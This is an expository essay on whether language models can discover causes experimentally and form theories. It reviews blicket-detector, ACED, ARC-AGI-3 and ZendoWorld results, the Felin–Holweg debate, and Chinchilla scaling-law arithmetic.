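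Vashishtha and colleagues showed with small networks that more general learning is possible. None of these training experiments included people, who might also learn a test's patterns after 2,000 worked examples.

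## Finding causes by experiment

CLadder's questions name the variables and supply the facts, so a model only has to draw the conclusion. Someone whose lamp has gone out has to think of the possible causes, such as the bulb, fuse, switch or socket, and choose which to test. If the bulb lights up in a working lamp, almost anyone can conclude that it is fine. An experiment can separate causal graphs that fit the same observations, but only if the experimenter changes the right thing.

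### Children and the blicket detector

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a well-known test of this skill, the blicket detector, in 2000. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a device that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Any one blicket sets it off under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all the blickets to be on it together.

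Suppose a child knows that exactly two of three objects, A, B and C, are blickets, but not which two or which rule applies. Three pairs and two rules make six possibilities. If A alone lights the box, the rule must be "or" and A must be a blicket. Testing B alone then distinguishes the two remaining possibilities. If A alone doesn't light the box, four possibilities remain, and the child needs two more well-chosen tests.

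*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the information a test gives as log₂(N before / N after), where N is the number of possibilities that still fit the results. Here a lit box gives log₂(6/2) = 1.58 bits, and a dark one gives log₂(6/4) = 0.58 bits. Under an "and" rule, a single blicket never lights the box, so such rules usually take more tests to find.

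Experiments with the detector showed that even young children can work out hidden causes from limited evidence. Preschoolers sometimes do better than adults, because they readily accept an "and" rule when the evidence supports one, while adults tend to assume "or". *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) reports that children who could play freely with a virtual detector explored it in many ways. An overhypothesis is a belief about what kind of rule to expect. For example, a child who has learned that one machine needs two objects may try pairs on the next.

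Gopnik thinks childhood exists partly for this sort of exploration. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, she calls childhood "a protected period of broad, high-temperature search" before adult life demands planning and focus. High temperature means varied attempts, as it does for a language model. She suggests this period may explain people's ability to innovate.

Gopnik and her colleagues call what language models do cultural transmission. In her view, the models gather and pass on what people have already discovered, but do not discover new causes themselves. In March 2025, she and three co-authors described large AI models in *Science* as "cultural and social technologies". Her July 2026 essay tells stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the folk tale of stone soup, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply all the real ingredients,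 which fits her view that the knowledge in a model comes from people.

AI has proved theorems nobody had proved before, so it does more than transmit existing knowledge. But proving a theorem doesn't require an experiment on the physical world, so Gopnik could still be right about causes.

### Language models with the same machine

Early language models did badly at blicket tasks. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reported that LaMDA, a Google model, largely could not keep track of the evidence, and suggested that such learning may require exploring the real world. According to Alderete and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models reliably identified "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. Adults have the same bias, and models may have picked it up from their writing.

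In June 2026, Samiei and colleagues, who include Gopnik, published a direct comparison. Adults aged 22 to 35 and six models tested four objects in any combination, for as long as they liked, and then named the objects that worked and the rule. The table shows how often they got both right:

| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
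| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the best people on "and" rules. But they defined the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded on "and" rules, it used about 10 tests, compared with 11 for successful adults. GPT-5's lead is uncertain because its 24 trials covered only six arrangements, four times each. No children took part, so the result doesn't test Gopnik's claim about them.

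The experiment also shows how much adults gain from running their own tests. On "and" rules, 69% of those who ran their own tests picked exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded. Proposing a test is of little use without seeing its result, though the mismatched results may also have confused people.

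Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence and verify the answer. They also added a monitor that could alert the model to a possible rule change. Over 1,085 trials of several versions of the task, the plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor helped keep the model from settling on an outdated rule. This suggests that part of the model's difficulty came from organising its search. But when the monitor alerted it, the model didn't have to notice for itself that the rule seemed to have changed, which is much of what it was supposed to discover.

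### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, tested 12 language models on problems with many more possible explanations than a blicket detector has. In each repair problem, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The model gets a report listing about 25 controls and 26 things it can measure, and may run 15 experiments. In each experiment, it either measures 400 units as they are, or sets any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 and measures the results. It can also write code to analyse the data. At the end, it recommends a fix and explains the cause.

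Some controls act on the cause, some only relieve symptoms, some do harm and some do nothing. Chen and colleagues assigned these roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. Even if each control had just one higher and one lower setting, there would be 50 single changes to try and 1,200 ways of changing two controls at once.

A simulator scores the recommended fix:

benefit = (output with the fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

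To be accepted, the repair must score at least 0.9, and the explanation must be mostly right about which measurement tracks the hidden cause, which measurements are false leads and which way each effective control works.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day instead of the optimal 25.6. This causes a shortage of micronutrients, which damages the leaves. The agent can measure dead leaf tissue and yield, but not the shortage. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants, so both are false leads. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause.

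A good investigator would change only the irrigation, see yield rise and leaf damage fall, and then try several frequencies. At 25.6 pulses, yield rises from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If no treatment can do better, one that raised yield to 900 would score (900 − 690) / (1,040 − 690) = 0.6 and fail.

The greenhouse is an example of one of nine causal structures. The table gives the percentage of systems that three leading models fixed, whether or not they explained the cause:

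| What makes the problem hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded variable looks like the cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The records leave out some cases | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| A control changes the reported outcome but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
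| Only a middle dose works | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The Opus figures cover 540 systems. The GPT figures are averages of three runs on 54 systems, so each GPT model made 18 attempts at each structure, and a score of 6% means one success.

The last three structures all need more than one change. The subgroup problems also have a second cause. Opus found exactly the right subgroup treatment three times, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause. The GPT models often handled pairs of controls that work together, so they could combine changes. They may have failed on independent causes because fixing one cause improves output enough to look like success.

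Across all nine structures, GPT-6 Astra's repairs were accepted 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol's 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Results varied a lot between runs. Sol's three runs on the same 54 systems gave 43%, 22% and 31%.

Gemini did much better in a separate test, where agents collected data to answer simple causal questions posed by Chen and colleagues, such as whether one variable affects another. Gemini got 96% to 100% right, depending on how the researchers organised its work, while Astra got 62% to 94%. Since Astra was better at repairs, this is good evidence that making repairs and answering set questions need different skills.

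### Where the investigations stop

Because the simulator can score any combination of settings, Chen and colleagues could check whether an agent had tried a working fix, even if it didn't recommend it. These are the percentages of systems on which agents reached each step in their first run:

| | Tested an effective control alone | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
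|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Opus often failed to test an effective control in isolation. The GPT models usually tested one, but then missed the right dose or a second control. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause.

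A simple script fixed 51% of the systems, nearly as many as the best agent, Astra, which fixed 53%. The script measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with output, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose of the best one or two. The correlations were often misleading, but testing both directions corrected many of the errors. The script explained causes poorly and fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or opposite effects in subgroups.

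The script also had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. At each turn, an agent saw only the original report, its latest result and its own notes, though it could use code to reread stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra its full conversation history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. The model was the same, so about a quarter of its failures in the first run probably came from losing track of evidence. Some of the gain may be luck, since Astra's other two ordinary runs gave 48% and 39%. Full history didn't help Sol. With it, Opus fixed more systems but explained hardly any more of them.

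These results suggest that memory and search cause many of the failures, and that a successful repair doesn't prove causal understanding. A script can fix half the systems just by trying likely settings and keeping what works. Causal understanding should help most when there are two causes, because the agent has to realise that its first fix leaves part of the problem unexplained. Even there, Chen and colleagues say they can't tell from their records whether the problem is poor causal reasoning, poor statistics or poor search.

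No people attempted the repairs. The only human input came from an annotator who labelled 48 steps of the agents' work on the question-answering test. ACED therefore shows a weakness of AI but doesn't show that people would do better. An engineer limited to 15 experiments, whose knowledge of greenhouses didn't help, might also struggle.

Developers can train a model to choose experiments. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) did this with a language model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it the causal graph and asked it to choose interventions for measuring how strongly the variables affected one another. During training, they rewarded it for the more informative of its own suggestions. In a system of five variables, its typical error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method with the same number of interventions. Without being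 told to, the model learned to concentrate its interventions on the causes of colliders (variables with more than one direct cause), a strategy with theoretical support.

### Hidden worlds with human scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games with no instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. It has a much better human baseline. ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only people who finished the level, which makes it a demanding standard.

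Memory affected Astra's results here too. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize points out that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

AI systems did less well on *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026), a set of 70 text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the models tested on every game, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules without any advice on strategy. Nearly all of its difficulty was therefore in discovering the rules rather than using them.

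For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on their first attempt. In his newsletter *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) describes this as individual people scoring 100%, and guesses that AI will reach human parity by the middle of 2027. But Battleday and colleagues don't report that anyone beat all 70 games, and many of their players were puzzle enthusiasts. The models won about 57 games if a game counts as won when any model beat it, which is closer to how Battleday and colleagues counted people.

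*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) has the clearest evidence of poorly chosen experiments. Players see pictures of coloured blocks, some of which follow a hidden rule such as "an odd number of pieces", and test their guesses about the rule by building new scenes. Nineteen people won 73% of their games on average, though they played only six of the 28 games. The best agents built on general-purpose models won 36% of all 28 games. The best of these agents won 59% when given written descriptions instead of pictures, so much of the problem was in seeing the blocks. The models were also small, or ran at a low reasoning setting.

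Even with written descriptions, the agents designed experiments that were less informative than random ones. A random scene would resolve about 0.39 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.25 or less for the agents' scenes. Many of the agents' scenes repeated earlier ones. Players also had to predict whether each new scene would fit the rule. People were right 54% of the time, while one type of agent was right about 80% of the time but won far fewer games than people did. This may be because the agent tested scenes whose results it could already predict, and a yes-or-no test provides the most information when both answers are equally likely.

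Being able to intervene doesn't always help a model identify causes. In one set of problems in the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40% at working out the direction of causes from observations alone, but 32% when it chose its own interventions.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared how people and agents change their approach between attempts at unfamiliar games, with 21 to 30 college students per game. The best student scored higher than any of the AI systems. Consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents. After a worse attempt, these students set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Picking out the best students exaggerates the human lead, but the difference in style resembles Gopnik's distinction between exploring and exploiting what one already knows.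 She associates exploiting with adults, so children might differ from these agents even more.

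## Whether only people reason from theories

Some of the agents in these games and repairs failed because they chose poor experiments. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study business strategy, would expect this. In *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024), they argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about what causes what and use them to choose experiments that produce new data. In their view, original ideas come from this causal reasoning.

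A language model learns which words tend to go together, so Felin and Holweg think it can only restate what people have already written, apart from the occasional fluke. They think people can do more because a person can hold a belief that the evidence doesn't yet favour, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, since a rational person should believe things only as strongly as the evidence supports. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on it, because such a belief gives someone a reason to look for evidence.

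### Powered flight

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued from birds that human flight was impossible. He pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, that heavy ones such as turkeys and bustards struggled to take off, and that ostriches didn't fly at all. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, died attempting to fly in 1896. When Samuel Langley's machine failed in public in 1903, the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks later.

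Wilbur Wright had written that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". While LeConte looked at birds' weight, the Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes, sizes and angles in it. They found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift, which came from a single wing shape, were too high.

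The example shows how a theory directs experiments. Someone who thought weight was the obstacle would have had little reason to test wing shapes. Dividing the problem also changed what could be learned from a crash, because a glider that crashes for lack of steering is no evidence that its wings produce too little lift.

The Wright brothers' case is a weaker example of belief without data. They had evidence from birds, Lilienthal's records and reports of many other attempts, and Felin and Holweg say that the brothers' confidence grew as they studied how flight works, which is ordinary learning from evidence. Karim Lakhani of Harvard makes a similar objection in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate in which Felin also took part. Lakhani points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of research. LeConte also had a theory, that weight limits flight,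 so the example contrasts a good human theory with a bad human theory.

### Words heard and tokens read

Felin and Holweg also compare how children and models learn language. A young child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by age five. They estimate that an early 2024 model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 356,000 times as much. They conclude that the words children hear can hardly account for what they later say, so children must be building something like a theory of the language.

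This is good evidence that children learn language from far fewer words than models do. But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because children also see, touch and move things as they listen, and a model's text covers law, chemistry and many languages that no five-year-old knows.

The comparison doesn't show what either learner can do afterwards. A pianist who needed ten times as many lessons as another may end up playing just as well. Slow learning would be a serious handicap in a new field that has few results to learn from, but a model that needed trillions of tokens in training may need very little data for its next problem. GPT-5 worked out the blicket detector's "and" rule in about 10 tests, roughly as many as successful adults needed.

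### Whether predicting rules out theorising

A system trained to predict could still form theories, contrary to Felin and Holweg's central premise, because training only rewards good predictions, however the network arrives at them. A program that predicts eclipses could memorise past dates or learn how the Earth and Moon move, and the second would amount to a theory. Felin and Holweg could reply that good predictions don't guarantee a true theory, since Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets well using a model with the Earth at the centre. That is a reason to do experiments, but it doesn't distinguish AI from people, who had the same difficulty when they only watched the sky.

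In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (April 2024), Rosco Hunter replied to an early version of the paper. He argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model can learn to predict a suitable next action just as it learns to predict the next word. The agents that learned to experiment by imitating recordings are evidence for this. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model unable to act can't gain new knowledge of its surroundings. That doesn't rule out an agent with tools gaining such knowledge, because it can act.

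Felipe Csaszar, another participant in the 2026 debate, points out that people also learn only from past experience. Felin answers that combining old ideas doesn't explain how anyone finds the few useful combinations among an enormous number of useless ones. He thinks people use theories to decide what is relevant, while AI relies on what has occurred together before. It is fair to ask how any account of creativity explains this search, but AI systems have found useful combinations in mathematics, so they must have some way of choosing them.

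Some philosophers go further than Felin. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (2024) draws on Karl Popper and David Deutsch to argue that generalising from data never produces new explanations. Einstein's theory of gravity, for instance, eliminated the force that Newton's theory described. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) similarly argues, citing the physicist Max Planck, that some discoveries begin only when scientists can no longer keep a theory's existing rules.

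Felin and Holweg are right that no set of data logically implies a new theory. But Popper thought people guess theories and then try to refute them, and a guess can come from anywhere. Even if a model's new ideas were all flukes, as Felin and Holweg suspect, a system that generated many and tested them could still make discoveries, as FunSearch did.

### Theories from models and scientists

The most direct comparison of theory-building is by Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students to predict which features of academic papers go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and to write theories explaining why. A score of 1 meant that the predictions matched the patterns in real papers perfectly, and random guessing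 would score 0:

| | Average model | Average person | Models pooled | People pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |

On pairs of features for gender, both the models and the people did little better than chance. In the other cases, the average model matched or beat the average person. On single features, pooling predictions helped people more than it helped models, probably because people's errors differed more from one another. However, the lead of the pooled human predictions was statistically significant only for race.

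Raters who didn't know the source thought the models' theories were better. Those theories had more parts, but the extra parts weren't associated with more accurate predictions, so some of the complexity was superficial. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI is a good "articulator" of theories but can't create them. Li and colleagues can't settle whether it can, because they tested predictions of correlations rather than of the effects of interventions, and didn't require anyone to overturn an accepted view.

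In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Csaszar and his co-authors found that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Investors rated the models' business plans higher on average than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. However, nobody carried out the models' plans, and AI's research proposals also looked better before anyone tried them.

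### Models that know only the past

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything published until then. They say it would dismiss Galileo's view that the Earth moves round the Sun, because Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers would dominate its training text. It would be more likely to accept astrology, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in popular writings.

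A newer version of this argument, in *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026), is that breakthroughs are out of reach because training favours common ideas and software often discards the least likely next words before choosing one. But an unusual idea doesn't need unusual words. If each word in a 100-word passage had a probability of 0.5, the passage as a whole would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so models write very improbable texts all the time. A series of likely steps can also lead to a conclusion that nobody has written down, as in a proof.

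Models can also state unpopular views. Claude 3 Sonnet told Hunter that a table isn't conscious, but when he asked it to answer as a creative scientist who justifies unexpected phenomena, it suggested that a table might have some rudimentary awareness. This counters the claim that a model can only repeat the consensus, but a similar prompt could produce a defence of astrology, so it doesn't answer Felin and Holweg's question of how the model would tell Galileo from the astrologers.

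Researchers have trained models only on old text. Felin cites Ranke-4B, a set of models from the University of Zurich with training cutoffs such as 1913 and 1946, as a test of the 1633 thought experiment. He says they only reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time, but he doesn't describe anyone giving one of these models the evidence behind a later discovery.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that behaved much as he would predict. It explained Bitcoin through the ritual jade of the Zhou dynasty, and artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. But a Qing dynasty scholar who was given only the word "Bitcoin" might have done no better.

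The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes something closer to a real test. The developer took a model trained on text from before 1900 and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that contradict the physics in that text. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Even a correct explanation would be hard to interpret, because whoever chose the observations already knew that they had overturned the old physics. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that the model also learned to follow instructions by training on a modern AI's answers. Those answers could have passed on modern ideas.

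Researchers can keep later knowledge out of a language model almost entirely. *A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, a model whose training answers came from historical sources. The researchers tested it and Talkie, a larger model, for knowledge of events after their cutoffs. At most 0.1% of the events had leaked into either model by a strict standard, and at most 0.9% by a looser one.

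These models were trained on too little text for a failure to mean much. According to *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026), Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 127 times as much. *GPT-1905*, which learned Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity, was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. Nearly every physicist alive in 1905 failed to discover relativity, so the same failure wouldn't set *GPT-1905* apart from them.

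A large modern model can't take the test instead, because it already knows the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling such a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the effect of that knowledge by giving an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asking which was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when they were replaced, where guessing would get 50%. Even then, it picked relativity every time, because the formula revealed which theory it was. Replacing the names also removed much of what a physicist would use to judge, so the 48% is weak evidence that the model has poor judgment.

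### Whether believing against the evidence helps

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose flight as their example because the belief turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions. One of the disputes in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* illustrates this. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and his colleagues reported crystals with a symmetry that textbooks ruled out. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, wrongly insisted for years, despite the evidence, that these were ordinary crystals grown together.

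To know whether such beliefs are an advantage, we would need to count the failures too. Felin cites a 2025 study by Gius, which found that disagreement among the judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success. The study is better evidence than a famous example. But a start-up that divides the judges already has some supporters, and a computer could use their disagreement to make predictions.

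Felin and Holweg also overstate their case when they say that no rational Bayesian, meaning someone who updates probabilities as evidence comes in, should have believed in powered flight. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that flight was possible, and that if it was, each attempt had a 1% chance of success. If flight was possible, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. After seeing those failures, the person should put the chance that flight is possible at 0.61 / (0.61 + 1), or about 38%. So the Wrights could rationally have been quite hopeful. *Theory-Based Decisions*, an introduction to Felin's school of thought, accepts that Bayesians can start from different beliefs, though it doubts that their methods explain where new ideas come from.

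An idea can also be worth testing when it is probably false. If an experiment costs $1,000 and success would be worth $1 million, a 1% chance of success is enough to justify running it. Felin and Holweg come close to denying the difference between believing an idea and thinking it worth testing, because they measure a belief by how likely someone is to act on it. That measure wrongly implies that people who buy lottery tickets believe they will win.

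Conviction may still matter for people, who need a reason to keep going through years of failure. An AI agent can keep going because someone tells it to, as Claude did after its 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, but it needs a way to find out which of its guesses are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats a discovery as a true statement that was not in the training data, and derives a mathematical limit on a fixed model's ratio of discoveries to false conjectures. Like a bold scientist, a model that goes further beyond its data therefore needs more checking.

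Felin describes a study by Bonelli that shows a drawback of relying on past patterns. Venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes, and less in the unusual ones that occasionally became huge. This is a good reason not to let such tools choose investments alone, but it is weak evidence about a reasoning model that could build a case for an unusual company.

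Li and colleagues found that models revised their theories to fit new evidence more often than scientists did, while the scientists' revisions depended more on how wrong their predictions had been. Felin might say that the models would have given up on flight after Lilienthal's death. The study can't show which approach is better, because it didn't follow anyone through a long series of experiments.

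### Findings from 2026

Felin and Holweg wrote about the AI of early 2024 and accepted that future systems might reason as people do. In the 2026 debate, Felin was less cautious and argued that AI is backward-looking "by construction".

The argument fits some of the weaknesses that tests found in 2026. In ZendoWorld, agents designed experiments that were less informative than random ones. In ACED's repair problems, agents almost never fixed systems with two independent causes. People also posed the problems behind AI's best-known mathematical results, and Felin and Holweg consider formulating a problem a higher form of intelligence than solving one.

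Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model can't solve new problems doesn't fit the proofs. They could reply that a proof needs no new data from the world. But the models' refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also evidence against the 1633 thought experiment, because researchers had long relied on that hypothesis.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to dismiss, because it had to discover each game's rules by playing and usually needed fewer actions than the median person who succeeded. It must have formed some idea of how each game worked and used it to choose its actions, which is close to what Felin and Holweg mean by reasoning from a theory. But unlike the Wrights, Astra didn't have to decide which problem was worth years of work.

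## What making a model larger does

GPT-6 Astra can do things that Felin and Holweg thought language models couldn't. The claim that making models larger won't be enough for them to match people depends partly on whether Astra can do these things because it is larger.

Making a model larger can mean three things. Developers can add parameters and change nothing else, not even the amount of training text. They can increase parameters, text and computation together but keep the same pretraining method. Or they can do that and also spend more computation on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning before each answer. AI companies now do the third, so an argument against adding parameters alone has little bearing on their models.

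### The Chinchilla formula

Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training compute, the total number of operations, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, training a larger model means using less text.

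To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and data:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Pretraining reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The size term, A/Nᵃ, is the increase in loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/Dᵇ, is the increase from having limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

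They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives:

size term = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083

data term = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163

loss = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

An infinitely large model trained on the same text as Chinchilla would have no size term, but its data term would be unchanged. Its loss would be 1.85, only 0.08 lower than Chinchilla's, which means it would give the tokens that actually came next about 9% more probability on average. Training Chinchilla on ten times as much text, without making it larger, would lower the loss by nearly as much. So if "scale" means only adding parameters, the sceptics are right that the gains soon run out, at least for predicting text.

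The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their version is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With the new constants, Chinchilla's size term is still 0.08, so the conclusion about an infinitely large model holds. But the data term falls from 0.16 to about 0.075, so a shortage of text is no worse than a shortage of parameters. The new constants also imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the old ones implied about 70.

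Loss falls further when the training text grows along with the model. By the corrected formula, ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which together take a hundred times the compute, would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. That removes a little over half of the avoidable loss, the part above E. Another hundredfold increase in compute would remove a little over half of what was left, or about 0.04. The loss would keep falling with further scaling, but each hundredfold increase would lower it by less than half as much as the one before.

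These figures are rough, because even Chinchilla was more than four times larger than the models behind the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict the loss of bigger training runs from smaller ones, and found that the errors grew with the difference in compute. The constants also apply to one training setup, and a better network design or cleaner text would change them.

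### Why a lower loss doesn't show which abilities improve

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't depend on reasoning. Suppose a 10,000-token article has one token that depends on a point about cause and effect, and a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 99%. The article's loss drops by log(99) / 10,000, or about 0.0005. If the model instead got slightly better at punctuation and common phrases, so that its probability for every token rose from 50% to 51%, the loss would drop by 0.02, about 40 times as much.

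Chinchilla's exam results show how uneven the gains can be across subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters. The two used about the same training compute because Gopher was trained on much less text. Chinchilla predicted every kind of text in the main comparison better than Gopher did. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It scored 18 points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics but slightly lower in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Those four differences are small enough to be due to chance, but nobody could have predicted from the loss, which measures error in predicting text, that physics would improve so much and logic would not.

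The same is true of much larger improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecast that a bigger model will have a loss of 1.89 is therefore not a forecast of whether it will reason well about causes.

Loss is an even worse guide to originality, because it measures how well a model predicts what other people wrote. A model could improve at that without producing more varied ideas, and on the tests of divergent thinking, larger models' answers were often no more varied than smaller models' answers.

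### How large the leading models are

Early language models grew mainly by adding parameters. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the largest model of early 2022 had 530 billion, three times as many as GPT-3 two years before, but developers still trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens. Since then, the amount of text has grown much more than the number of parameters at work. In this table, the operations are rough figures for pretraining:

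| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 10²⁵ |

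DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses only about 3% of them for any one token, which is less than a third of GPT-3's total. It was also trained on 110 times as much text.

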